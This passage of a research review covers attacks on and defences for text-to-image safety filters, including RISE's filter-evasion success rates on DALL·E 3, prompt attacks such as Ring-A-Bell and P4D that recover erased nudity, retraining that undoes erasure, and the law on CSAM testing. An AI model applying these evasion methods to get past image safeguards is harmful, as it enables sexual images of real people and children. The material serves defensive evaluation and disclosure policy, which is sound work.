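The paper gives no confidence intervals for these rates. The second stage used 1,500 pictures, or about 500 prompts, so the 95% interval would be roughly 11% to 17% for DALL·E 3 and 2% to 5% for GPT-Image-2. The true uncertainty is larger because prompts from the same strategy tend to succeed or fail together, but the difference between the two models is still too large to be due to chance.

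For the other kinds of content, people didn't review every flagged picture. The researchers usually labelled a sample and multiplied Gemini's rate by its precision on that sample. On Nano Banana 2, this reduced the rate for graphic violence from 54.9% to 20.9%. The correction takes little work, and other researchers could apply it to their own results, but any error in the small sample carries over into the corrected rate.

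### Limits of the audit

A company that sells AI security benefits if commercial services look vulnerable and if its own attack looks better than its rivals'. This incentive doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it matters because the researchers labelled the images themselves. The annotators had no detailed rubric, and the paper doesn't mention hiding from them which attack had produced an image. With a kappa of about 0.5, many pictures left room for judgement. The researchers did count only explicit violations, which lowers the measured success rate of their own attack as well as the others.

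The researchers' versions of rival attacks were best-effort reproductions. FGPI had no released code, so they rebuilt it from the published description. RPG-RT's ten test prompts weren't public, so they substituted 33 others. For PGJ and MACPrompt, they used a different language model because the original ones now refuse the task. The close match with published results on open models suggests that the reproductions of SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt were sound. It is weaker evidence about DALL·E 3, where a slightly worse reproduction might turn a low success rate into zero.

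The comparison also gave RISE some advantages. RISE was built around Gemini's verdicts, while most of its rivals pursued other goals, and it used 4,000 pictures per service, compared with 990 queries in each round of RPG-RT's training. Some of the published comparisons also mix rates per prompt with rates per picture. On DALL·E 3, RPG-RT with the better reward produced a flagged picture on 1.7% of its queries. RISE succeeded on 24.4% of prompts with three tries at each, which is about 9% per try if the tries were independent. Comparing 1.7% with 24.4% would therefore exaggerate RISE's lead, which is about fivefold when both rates are per picture.

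The human-confirmed rates probably underestimate how often the attack worked, because people appear to have reviewed only the images that the automatic judge had flagged, as in Jin and colleagues' benchmark. If Gemini missed 30% of the explicit images, as it did in the labelled set, the true rate on DALL·E 3 could be closer to 19% than 13%.

Despite these weaknesses, the central finding about judges is well supported. It doesn't depend on how well the researchers reproduced anyone's attack, and the judges differ by far more than disagreement among annotators could plausibly explain.

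### Why another study found more than 50%

Xie and colleagues reported a more than 50% chance of getting a prohibited image from DALL·E 3, about four times the human-confirmed rate in *RISE*. Differences in measurement could explain the entire gap.

The number of attempts alone might explain a large difference in reported success rates. If each picture has a 4.7% chance of success, an attacker who makes 15 pictures has a 51% chance of at least one explicit result. A study that allowed 15 tries per request would then report "more than 50%" for an attack no stronger than RISE.

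Xie and colleagues may also have used a wider definition of a prohibited image. Their figure is for "NSFW" images, while *RISE* counted only explicit female nudity and excluded borderline pictures. On DALL·E 3, *RISE* reported a much higher rate for hateful or dehumanising images, with 69.9% of prompts flagged, or 32.9% after correcting for precision. The choice of judge could make a similar difference, since InternVL2 would have given a rate of 63% for a set of pictures in which people found 28%.

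Xie and colleagues' attack may also have been better, because their rewriting model had learned to exploit a weakness in the image check, which is usually the harder layer to pass. *RISE* didn't test their method, so its zeros are not evidence against this. OpenAI may also have changed the filters between the two studies.

The 13.3% figure is the better-documented estimate of how often a determined attacker could get explicit nudity from DALL·E 3, because its denominator, number of tries and human review are all known. It covers only one attack, however, and others may succeed more often. Nobody can repeat either test through OpenAI's developer interface, which no longer offers DALL·E 3. The result for GPT-Image-2 will soon be equally hard to check, because OpenAI announced in November that it would shut that model down on 10 February 2027.

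## Changing the generator so that it does not produce sexual images

The attacks described so far all depend on a generator that can still make the prohibited picture. Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCO*, argue that filters fail because the model behind them has learned to produce such pictures. If the generator couldn't make sexual images, even a prompt that got past every filter wouldn't produce one. The results of *T2I-RiskyPrompt* on unfiltered generators support this, since PixArt-alpha produced far fewer risky pictures from sexually explicit prompts than Stable Diffusion 1.4 did.

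A disadvantage of changing the generator is that the change applies to every user. A provider can set a filter strictly for a children's website and leniently for an art school, but a model that can no longer draw nude bodies can't draw them for the art school either.

Developers can remove sexual images from the training data, alter a trained model so that it no longer produces them, or guide the model away from them each time it generates a picture.

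### Removing sexual images from the training data

Stability AI trained versions 1.x of Stable Diffusion on web images that included pornography, but used an automatic filter to remove adult images before training version 2.0, released in November 2022. Comparing these versions is therefore a useful test of data filtering. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the 4,703 prompts in I2P. The detector NudeNet found 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, so the filtered model still produced about half as many.

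The filtered model, version 2.0, produced more sexual images when given adversarial prompts. When Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues ran prompts from the Ring-A-Bell attack, NudeNet flagged 86.3% of the pictures from version 2.0, only slightly fewer than the 89.5% from version 1.4. With MMA-Diffusion's prompts, the rate fell from 76.7% to 21.2%. The filtering may not be the reason for that drop, because MMA-Diffusion had optimised its prompts for the text encoder in versions 1.x, and version 2.0 uses a different one.

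In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted user-made variants of the models on Civitai, a site where users share models and pictures. They found 37,075 variants of version 1.x tagged as NSFW, but only 186 of version 2.x. This 200-fold difference exaggerates the effect of filtering, because version 2.x was unpopular for other purposes too. The paper's ratios imply about 75,700 variants of version 1.x without the tag and about 930 of version 2.x. For every 100 untagged variants, there were therefore about 49 NSFW ones for version 1.x and 20 for version 2.x. However, one user wrote that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it couldn't make sexual images, so its general unpopularity may be partly a result of the filtering.

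A developer's statement that it filtered its training data is weak evidence that the filtering worked. Alibaba reported filtering all the training data for its video model Wan 2.1, yet Kamachee and colleagues found that the Wan 2.x family was the most widely used for sexual content among ten open video models. Alibaba gave no details of its method and didn't answer the researchers' questions.

Users complained that Stable Diffusion 2.0 was poor at generating celebrities and artists' styles as well as nudity. It is hard to tell how many of these problems came from removing sexual images, because training such a model takes about 150,000 hours of graphics-card time and few people can afford to repeat it with only that changed. A filter that removes every picture of nudity would also remove classical nudes and many medical photographs. None of these comparisons measured how much worse the model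 became at art or medical illustration.

Kamachee and colleagues write that someone who holds the weights of a model trained on filtered data can always teach it to make sexual images, given enough training. They still recommend filtering, because that person has to add an ability the model lacks, and many potential abusers may not make the effort. The Civitai figures fit this argument, but the versions also differ in other ways, so the figures can't isolate the effect of filtering.

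### A test of removing images of children

Some child-safety proposals would remove images of children from the training data instead of, or as well as, sexual images. Ana-Maria Cretu of the German research centre CISPA led a study of this approach, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2026). The researchers concluded that current filtering methods offer limited protection for closed models and none for models whose weights are public.

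*Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), an account published by CISPA, describes a test of dataset filtering. The researchers couldn't test the prohibited content itself, so they used a lawful substitute, a picture of a child wearing glasses. They trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public collections and compared how many requests each model needed to produce such a picture. Filtering added at most about ten requests. The researchers had also tested more than twenty automatic methods for finding images of children, which detected about 94% of them.

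The filtering affected harmless pictures too. When asked for a "mother", the unfiltered models often drew a woman with a baby. The filtered models left out the baby, as intended, but also made the woman look noticeably older.

A child wearing glasses is an imperfect stand-in, and Cretu calls for better ones that researchers can test legally. The figures also don't apply directly to removing sexual images, which requires a different detector and removes different pictures. But they show why developers should test what a filtered model can generate instead of relying on the detector's accuracy.

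### Erasing a concept from a trained model

Concept erasure takes much less computation than training a new model. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), proposed by Gandikota and colleagues, needs only a word for the concept and no new images. It reverses classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely. In guidance, the network predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it. The difference represents what the prompt adds, and the program exaggerates that difference.

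ESD keeps the original model unchanged and trains a copy to do the opposite for one concept. Write x_t for the noisy picture at step t, c for the concept and ε* for the original model's prediction. The copy learns to predict

ε(x_t, c, t) = ε*(x_t, t) − η · [ε*(x_t, c, t) − ε*(x_t, t)]

The part in square brackets is what the concept adds, and η sets how strongly the copy moves away from it. Suppose a developer wants to erase cats, and the original model predicts 5 without a prompt and 7 with the prompt "cat". The concept adds 2, so the copy learns to predict 3 if η is 1, and −1 if η is 3. Training takes 1,000 such updates.

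For nudity, the researchers changed only layers that don't read the prompt directly, so that the erasure would work even when a prompt doesn't mention nudity, as is the case for many I2P prompts. With η at 1, the number of images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134, compared with 417 for the model trained on filtered data.

Stronger erasure did more damage to other content. The researchers tested this by using a classifier to check whether ten kinds of everyday objects were still recognisable in pictures.

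| Erasure strength (η) | Reduction in nudity | Reduction in classifier accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The last step, from 88% to 92%, more than doubled the damage. The same trade-off appears in a different kind of generator, which builds a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a text. *Obliviate* (2026) reports that stronger erasure generally removed more of the target but also lowered image quality, severely for one of the models.

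FID, a standard measure of image quality, compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and a lower score is better. The original Stable Diffusion scored 14.50, while ESD scored 13.68 at η = 1 and 17.27 at η = 3. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that mild erasure may have improved the score because the reference photographs contain no nudity. For the same reason, the score would hardly change if the model had become useless for life drawing or anatomy.

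The erasure is meant to apply everywhere, so it makes no exception for paintings or medical diagrams. It can also affect images of clothed people. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) reports that erasing "nudity" this way disrupts the related concept "person". It proposes training the model on pairs of unsafe and safe images so that it can learn what should stay the same. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) finds that many erasure techniques either suppress neighbouring concepts or let the erased concept return.

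### Prompts that recover erased content

Two attacks published in 2023 showed that a prompt alone could circumvent the erasure. Gandikota and colleagues had written earlier that year that nobody could do so, even with access to the model's weights.

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, suspected that removal methods mainly break the link between a concept and its usual words, and that other wordings might still lead to the same content. Their program, Ring-A-Bell, searches for such wordings using only a text encoder, so it needs no access to the model under test. Its prompts increased the rate of inappropriate images by more than 30% for most of the removal methods they tested.

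The other was Prompting4Debugging (P4D), by Chin and colleagues. It compares a protected model with an unprotected one to find a prompt that makes the first behave like the second. This requires the protected model's weights. *SteerDiff* (Zhang, He and Chen, 2024) reports that P4D could turn about half of the prompts that safeguards had blocked into ones that worked.

Developers have since built erasure methods to withstand such attacks, but the attacks still sometimes work. Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues tested several defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4 using four published sets of attack prompts. ESD and the newer RECE edit the model's weights, while SLD-Max and SAFREE steer the model during generation. The table shows the share of prompts that produced an image NudeNet flagged.

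| Attack prompts | No defence | ESD | RECE | SLD-Max | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 89.5% | 23.2% | 3.2% | 72.6% | 52.6% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 67.9% | 14.8% | 11.1% | 30.9% | 22.2% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 76.7% | 6.2% | 32.0% | 52.5% | 33.6% |
| P4D | 34.1% | 2.7% | 4.4% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Average | 67.1% | 11.7% | 12.7% | 40.7% | 28.3% |

Erasure did much better than steering in this test. However, RECE stopped nearly all of Ring-A-Bell's prompts but let through almost a third of MMA-Diffusion's, so resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to another.

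The low success rates for P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk probably understate how often an attacker would succeed with new prompts for each defence. Both attacks tailor their prompts to a particular protected model, but this test reused prompts that the attacks' inventors had published. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) notes that UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts don't transfer well between models. The test may also have missed some successes because NudeNet, which judged the images, fails to detect some explicit pictures.

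*Concept Acupuncturist* also compares newer erasure methods, including ConceptACP, which it introduces. The three newest, including ConceptACP, all did notably better than ESD. ConceptPrune, which switches off neurons associated with the target, had the lowest attack success rates. ConceptACP came second but is meant to preserve more of the unrelated content.

Other 2026 research found weaknesses that tests with prompts can miss. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 of 4,000 images from models altered by standard methods still contained the concept those methods were supposed to remove. The cause was the random starting noise, so a model might pass a test with one fixed seed and then produce the erased concept from the same prompt with another seed. An ordinary user could trigger this failure by accident. *AEGIS* (2026) likewise reports that models altered with ESD still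 produced nudity in response to harmless prompts.

Attackers who have the model's weights can also manipulate the prompt's embedding directly. *GRACE* (2026) found that several erased models were especially vulnerable to such attacks. According to *VisualErase* (2026), even the methods designed to be robust focus on prompts and embeddings, and they can leave the model able to draw the concept without any text.

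### Whether erasure survives further training

Someone who has a model's weights can retrain it on the content that was erased. Kamachee and colleagues describe most current erasure methods as brittle because training on a small number of examples can partly undo them. They cite one 2025 method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images and still let the model learn from harmless ones.

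That is an improvement, but 2,500 steps is a modest amount of training, two and a half times the number of updates ESD uses to erase a concept. The comparison is rough because a step can involve one image or many. The result gives a lower limit on the effort needed, but does not guarantee protection against someone who trains for longer.

Few developers seem to test whether further training would restore or add sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for the ten open video models in their study and found no mention of such a test. Much of the misuse they describe involves variants that users have trained, so testing only the original model misses much of the risk.

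### Steering the model during generation

Steering intervenes while the model generates each image, without changing the model's weights. A provider can turn it on without retraining and adjust its strength later. Anyone running an open-weight model can also turn it off, so these methods protect only services whose operators want to use them.

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends classifier-free guidance. Besides the predictions with and without the user's prompt, the network makes a third prediction for a text that describes unsafe content. The program then moves the picture towards the prompt and away from the unsafe text. In the cat example, if the prompt adds 3 to a value and the word "cat" adds 2, the program might use 3 − 2 = 1. The real method adjusts the strength of this correction during generation.

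On I2P, SLD removed less nudity than ESD. The published FID was 16.90 for SLD's medium setting and 18.76 for its strongest, SLD-Max, compared with 14.50 for the unprotected model. Gandikota and colleagues measured worse values for the two settings, 18.71 and 25.29. SLD-Max therefore lowers image quality considerably, yet nearly three quarters of Ring-A-Bell's prompts still succeeded against it.

*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that adding SLD to an erased model as a second safeguard doesn't work well. This is probably because SLD steers the image away from whatever the model associates with the unsafe text. After erasure, the model no longer associates the word "nudity" with nudity, so steering away from it achieves little.

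SteerDiff, by Zhang, He and Chen, changes the prompt's embedding before generation starts. A small classifier looks for unsafe words and phrases, and a matrix W moves the embedding e of each one towards a safer meaning:

e_new = s · W · e + (1 − s) · e

The strength s lies between 0 and 1. The researchers trained W on pairs of unsafe and safe phrases. One of their examples turns "a man got killed" into "a man got saved". The resulting picture may be good, but it isn't the one the user asked for, and it would be useless to someone illustrating a history book.

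SteerDiff applies the same matrix and strength to every kind of unsafe content. The researchers acknowledge that it therefore can't reduce violence while allowing nudity, which a service for artists might want. It also does nothing if its classifier misses a phrase, so it has the same basic weakness as a prompt detector.

### Rewriting the prompt after a bad picture

DiSCO treats the generator as a black box, so it can be used with closed models. If NudeNet flags the first picture the system makes, a language model adds words to the end of the prompt, and DiSCO searches for the addition that leads to the safest result. A candidate's score rises as the new picture's CLIP embedding gets closer to those of 25 safe pictures and further from those of 25 unsafe ones, all labelled by people.

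Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues tested it with four attacks, both on four undefended generators and on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of the four defences in the table above. The average success rate fell from 32.9% to 18.8%. The relative reduction was larger on the defended systems (52.5%) than on the undefended ones (37.3%).

NudeNet both decides which pictures DiSCO reworks and judges the results, so a service that simply blocked every picture NudeNet flagged would have a measured success rate of 0%. DiSCO's benefit is that about 43% of the prompts such a service would refuse produce an acceptable picture instead. A service using DiSCO would still have to block the rest, and neither DiSCO nor the measurement covers explicit pictures that NudeNet misses.

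Part of DiSCO's reduction in the success rate also comes from generating another picture. On 340 prompts whose first picture NudeNet had flagged, DiSCO reduced the rate from 100% to 63.1%. Adding random words without any search reduced it to 73.2%, which is nearly three quarters of DiSCO's reduction.

The search requires 180 draft pictures for each flagged prompt. Each draft takes four steps, so the search takes 720 steps in total, while many ordinary pictures take 50 or fewer. When the researchers applied DiSCO to harmless prompts, the match between picture and prompt fell by about 5%. In normal use, DiSCO would leave most harmless prompts alone. But a medical illustration that NudeNet flagged would go through the full search, and a more effective search would remove more of what the doctor needed the picture to show.

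### Repairing part of a picture

GuardPaint replaces only the prohibited part of a picture. During generation, a classifier looks for nudity and violence and marks the region that contains them. A second model proposes five replacements for that region. GuardPaint keeps the best one if it is safer and still fits the prompt and the surroundings. Otherwise, it leaves the picture unchanged, even if the picture is prohibited.

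*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) reports lower success rates for all the attacks tested. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DACA's success rate fell from 8.25% to 1.94% and SneakyPrompt's from 7.00% to 1.79%. The reductions were smaller on FLUX.1, where SneakyPrompt's rate fell from 8.25% to 6.99%.

The "before" and "after" figures probably come from different tests, so part of the difference may not be due to GuardPaint. The researchers took the "before" figures from the benchmark by Jin and colleagues and describe them as results for undefended models, but that benchmark used both a prompt checker and an image checker. It also used 400 prompts, and 1.94% of 400 isn't a whole number.

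The classifier found 78% of the images with nudity in its own test set. For each step that GuardPaint checks, a repair adds 7 to 8 seconds on the older models and about 20 seconds on FLUX.1. The recommended setting checks the last two steps. The researchers say that GuardPaint may mark the wrong region in highly stylised art.

Another problem with the policy is that GuardPaint cannot make exceptions for art, because its only categories are "safe", "nudity" and "violence". One of the paper's examples of an adversarial prompt asks for an oil painting of a classical Greek nude sculpture in a gallery. Many museums would display such a painting, and OpenAI's rules make exceptions for artistic contexts.

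### Stopping a picture early

The two predictions in classifier-free guidance can also help detect a prohibited picture before it is finished. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, compare the network's internal activity with and without the prompt at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. A simple classifier uses the differences to estimate whether the picture will be prohibited. If so, the program stops after step 15. The method does not change other pictures, so their quality is unaffected.

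The researchers trained the classifier on 144 examples of each prohibited concept and 256 harmless examples, without any attack prompts. They tested it on five generators with prompts for nudity and violence. With the threshold set to block 5% of harmless prompts, it detected between 92.4% and 95.8% of the unsafe ones, depending on the generator. The prompt detectors in the same test, including Latent Guard and GuardT2I, averaged 25% to 43%. The classifier's lowest detection rate for nudity was 78.4%, on MMA-Diffusion's prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

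The method wrongly stops some harmless requests that resemble prohibited ones. After some adjustment on similar examples, it stopped 5.27% of 1,600 such prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.25% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The other methods stopped between 7.8% and 38.4%. This is the most relevant of these tests for artists and doctors, although its results don't separate out their requests.

Stopping early saved 61% to 72% of the time needed to generate a picture. A whole service would save much less. If 1% of requests were prohibited and the detector caught 95% of them while stopping 5% of the others, it would stop about 6% of all pictures and save roughly 4% of the computing time. About five of every six stopped pictures would be harmless. A provider could instead use the detector's signal to decide which pictures to send to a slower and more accurate image checker. This would save less time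 but refuse fewer legitimate requests.

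## Disclosure, withheld material and the legal limits of testing

A paper that explains how to get past a filter helps both the people who repair filters and those who want to defeat them. The working prompt that a provider needs to reproduce the failure and check the repair also lets an abuser make pictures. Researchers therefore have to decide separately whether to publish the idea behind an attack, its code, the prompts it found and the resulting images.

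### What researchers release

Rando and colleagues published the concepts they had recovered from Stable Diffusion's safety checker, along with example prompts. SneakyPrompt published its code but shared its 200 test prompts only on request. DREAM released its finished attack prompts. The *RISE* researchers wanted to test JANUS, a similar attack from 2026, but its code and starting prompts had not been released.

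The RISE researchers promised to coordinate with the affected companies before publication, and to publish their code, their test system and the judging criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury. They withheld the strategies their search found, the final prompts and the unsafe images. They also withheld the criteria for hate and suicide, which they considered easier to misuse.

The withheld strategies may not be very hard to rediscover. RISE runs on a publicly available language model without further training, so someone with the code might find similar strategies by paying for a few thousand pictures. Withholding them still removes the quickest way past the filters and gives a provider a chance to notice an account making thousands of mostly unsuccessful attempts.

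### Openness and restraint

Rando and colleagues argued that a hidden filter keeps honest developers from finding and repairing its gaps. Later research gives some support for publishing attacks too, since Latent Guard, GuardT2I and SafeGuider all tested their defences on attacks that others had published. Unpublished code also makes results harder to check, as when the RISE researchers reconstructed FGPI. Outsiders will have a similar problem checking RISE, because they can't rerun the prompts behind its success rates.

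The main argument for restraint is that mistakes harm the people in the pictures. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that websites for "nudifying" pictures of real people have more than 40 million visitors a month. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 reported being a victim of deepfake nudes.

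These figures measure how common the harm is, but not how much of it comes from published attacks. Visitors to a nudifying site don't have to get past a filter, and neither does anyone who runs an open-weight model without one. A paper about a well-protected commercial service therefore probably adds much less harm than the totals suggest. It could still help someone who has only a mainstream chatbot and would copy a ready-made prompt but not install special software.

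Another reason for restraint is that repairs can be slow and incomplete, as Mindgard found with ChatGPT. But the RISE researchers found that companies often block prompts that once worked. Almost all of DREAM's published prompts failed on OpenAI's services, but this is weak evidence that patches make old prompts harmless. DREAM's developers had produced the prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and many may never have worked elsewhere.

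On balance, the evidence supports publishing the idea and the measurements but withholding working prompts until the provider has had time to respond. Defenders could still get the prompts on request. The delay is less effective for open-weight models, because a patch doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded.

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, set out such a procedure for their own detector, described below. They ask anyone who finds a way around it to report the weakness privately, with a demonstration and a planned publication date. They encourage the finder to publish once every organisation running the detector has the fix.

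### Reducing harm within a study

A harmless stand-in lets researchers study a mechanism without making the prohibited content. SneakyPrompt used cats and dogs as stand-ins. Kale and colleagues trained diffusion models on separate pictures of blond people and of people wearing glasses. Given enough training data, the models could draw blond people wearing glasses, although no training picture had combined the two. The experiment suggests that a model could also combine what it has learned from harmless pictures of children and from adult pornography. But glasses change only a small part of a picture, so the amount of data needed may be quite different for nudity. Cretu's study of filtered training data also used glasses and has the same limitation.

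When researchers have to make sexual images, they can restrict the test to invented adults, as Mindgard did in the tests it showed the BBC. This avoids targeting a real person, but it doesn't show whether a service protects real people. An invented face may also resemble a real person. Mai and colleagues describe a study in which an automatic measure matched synthetic faces to real ones in the training data, although human reviewers disagreed with some of the matches. Mai and colleagues also note that the law sets no exact similarity threshold at which a person becomes identifiable.

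Using existing pornography in research raises its own problem of consent. Suriyakumar and colleagues used adult images from public datasets and removed any that a detector flagged as possible child abuse. They acknowledge that the remaining images may include some published without consent, and they committed to deleting the images and the models trained on them when their paper was published. They call for research datasets that include only people who have agreed to be in them.

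The RISE paper masks its images. The masks protect readers but also prevent them from checking the researchers' labels against the images.

Someone still has to look at the unmasked pictures, and for RISE, members of the research team did. Three people labelled each of 433 DALL·E 3 pictures involving hate, violence, self-harm or suicide, and found 88 explicit violations. Using one annotator per picture would have cut the exposure by two thirds, but the team could not have measured how often people disagreed. An automatic judge can sort the pictures first, but it misses some violations. Kale and colleagues warn that reviewing child abuse material, or trying to get a model to produce it, can cause trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder.

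### Material that researchers may not create

None of these precautions makes it lawful to test directly whether a generator will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which depicts the sexual abuse of anyone under 18. In the UK it is illegal to create, possess or distribute such images, including AI-generated ones. The law in England and Wales covers cartoons and other unrealistic pictures as well as those that look like photographs, though the thresholds differ.

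Suriyakumar and colleagues write that in the US even an attempt to generate CSAM is unlawful, whatever the intent and whether or not it succeeds. Mai and colleagues give a more detailed account of the law. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects purely synthetic images unless they are obscene or show an identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 by banning obscene depictions. Whether a picture is obscene depends partly on community standards and on whether it has serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Researchers can't know in advance what a generator will draw or how a court would judge it, so the distinction between obscene and non-obscene images offers them little protection.

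Kale and colleagues summarise, mainly from a US perspective, what different groups may do:

| Group | Access CSAM | Train a detector on CSAM | Generate CSAM to test a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No |
| AI developers | Only in limited cases | Only in limited cases | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Police are therefore allowed to run the most direct test, but Kale and colleagues note that police forces may lack the money or technical expertise. Developers report either testing substitute concepts or avoiding such tests altogether. No standard test collection exists, because researchers couldn't legally hold one.

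Developers therefore have little direct evidence of whether their safeguards work against a growing form of abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet on the subject. The factsheet gives this as a 26,385% increase on the previous year, which implies 13 videos in 2024. Better detection may explain part of the rise.

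### Auditing a model without producing a picture

Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, have developed a way to test LoRA adaptors without producing any pictures. These adaptors are small add-on files that change what a generator draws. One might make a generator imitate watercolours, but offenders also train and exchange adaptors for making CSAM. A website that hosts adaptors could use the test to screen new files before anyone downloads them.

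The method, Gaussian probing, has four steps:

1. The program attaches the adaptor to the generator it was made for.
2. It feeds in random noise, without a prompt, and lets the generator begin its usual denoising calculations.
3. It records the activity in selected internal layers and averages it over the steps and the noise samples. It never converts the result into a picture.
4. A classifier compares these averages with those of known adaptors.

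In the simplest version, the summary of an adaptor Δ is

Φ(Δ) = (1 / mT) · Σ_j Σ_t H_t(Δ, ν_j)

where H_t is the internal activity at step t, ν_j is one of m noise samples and T is the number of steps. Suppose one of these averages is usually about 0.8 for watercolour adaptors and 0.2 for photographic ones. A new adaptor with an average of 0.75 would then probably produce watercolours. The real classifier weighs many such averages together.

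The law also limited the choice of method. An earlier technique needed sample images of the target content, which would be unlawful for CSAM. Other techniques adjust the input to make the classifier more accurate, but Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against this because the adjusted inputs might lead a model to generate CSAM, and a court might see that as intent. Authorised organisations, not the team, held the CSAM adaptors, and the team withheld how it gained access to them. Outsiders can't easily repeat the central test, but the paper also gives results for adaptors trained on adult pornography.

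The test found every CSAM adaptor in the sample: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1. This is 100% recall, though WebWire's press release of 13 July 2026, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, calls it "100 percent accuracy". Because the samples are small, the true recall could be as low as about 85%, 92% and 96% respectively. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that their results don't establish near-perfect detection in practice.

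The classifier wrongly flagged 4.21% of the harmless adaptors for FLUX.1 and fewer than 1% of those for the two older generators. It also flagged 1.90% of the adult pornography adaptors for FLUX.1, but some of these may really have been trained on CSAM, so they may not all be errors.

Even a low false positive rate would matter on a large hosting site. If 100 of 100,000 new adaptors were made for CSAM, and the test caught all of them with a 2% false positive rate, it would also flag about 2,000 legitimate adaptors. Only about one flag in 21 would be correct. Reviewers couldn't settle doubtful cases by generating a picture, so the site would have to look at other evidence or block many legitimate adaptors.

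The researchers also tried a simple disguise that changes an adaptor's weights but not its behaviour. On adaptors for adult content, their method's AUROC was 0.924 without the disguise and 0.943 with it. The AUROC of a method that reads the weights directly fell from 0.920 to 0.832 with the disguise. The researchers haven't shown that their method resists other kinds of disguise.

Gaussian probing only detects whether someone trained an adaptor directly on prohibited material. It can't show whether an ordinary generator can produce CSAM, or whether several harmless-looking adaptors could do so together. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) also concerns adaptors, so testing the generators themselves remains a separate problem.

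### Authorised testing in the UK and the US

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* could allow direct tests. Sections 111 and 112, which came into force on 29 June 2026, let the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against prosecution, but they don't permit any test by themselves. The defence can cover tests for CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

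The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, written in November 2025 while the bill was before Parliament, explains why. Companies that wanted to test a model for such material were legally blocked or faced serious legal risk, so they couldn't check whether their safeguards worked. Under the Act, the regulations may set conditions and fees for an authorisation and make a breach punishable by a fine. The government can also suspend or withdraw an authorisation. According to the memorandum, Parliament must approve the regulations but not each tester.

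The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK's AI Security Institute says it expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations. The statement lists safeguards still to be designed, including measures to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing. In November 2026, Mai and colleagues described the legal defence as not yet operational.

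The Act also affects people who hold or publish tools. One section, which was not yet in force by late August 2026, makes it an offence to possess a model adapted for creating CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. Once it is in force, a British organisation that holds such a model to test a detector will need a legal defence. Providing one is among the purposes of the testing defence, according to the factsheet.

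Another section, in force since 29 June, makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images of a person. Someone charged can argue that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from being used without the consent of the person depicted. The testing defence doesn't list this offence. Attack code designed to produce nude pictures of real people might fall under the offence, so researchers would need legal advice before publishing it.

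Mai and colleagues found no exemption for testing in US federal or state law. Some states have also restricted the tools, including Tennessee, which prohibits knowingly possessing a tool designed to create CSAM. Kale and colleagues ask policymakers to let vetted institutions run secure tests of limited scope.
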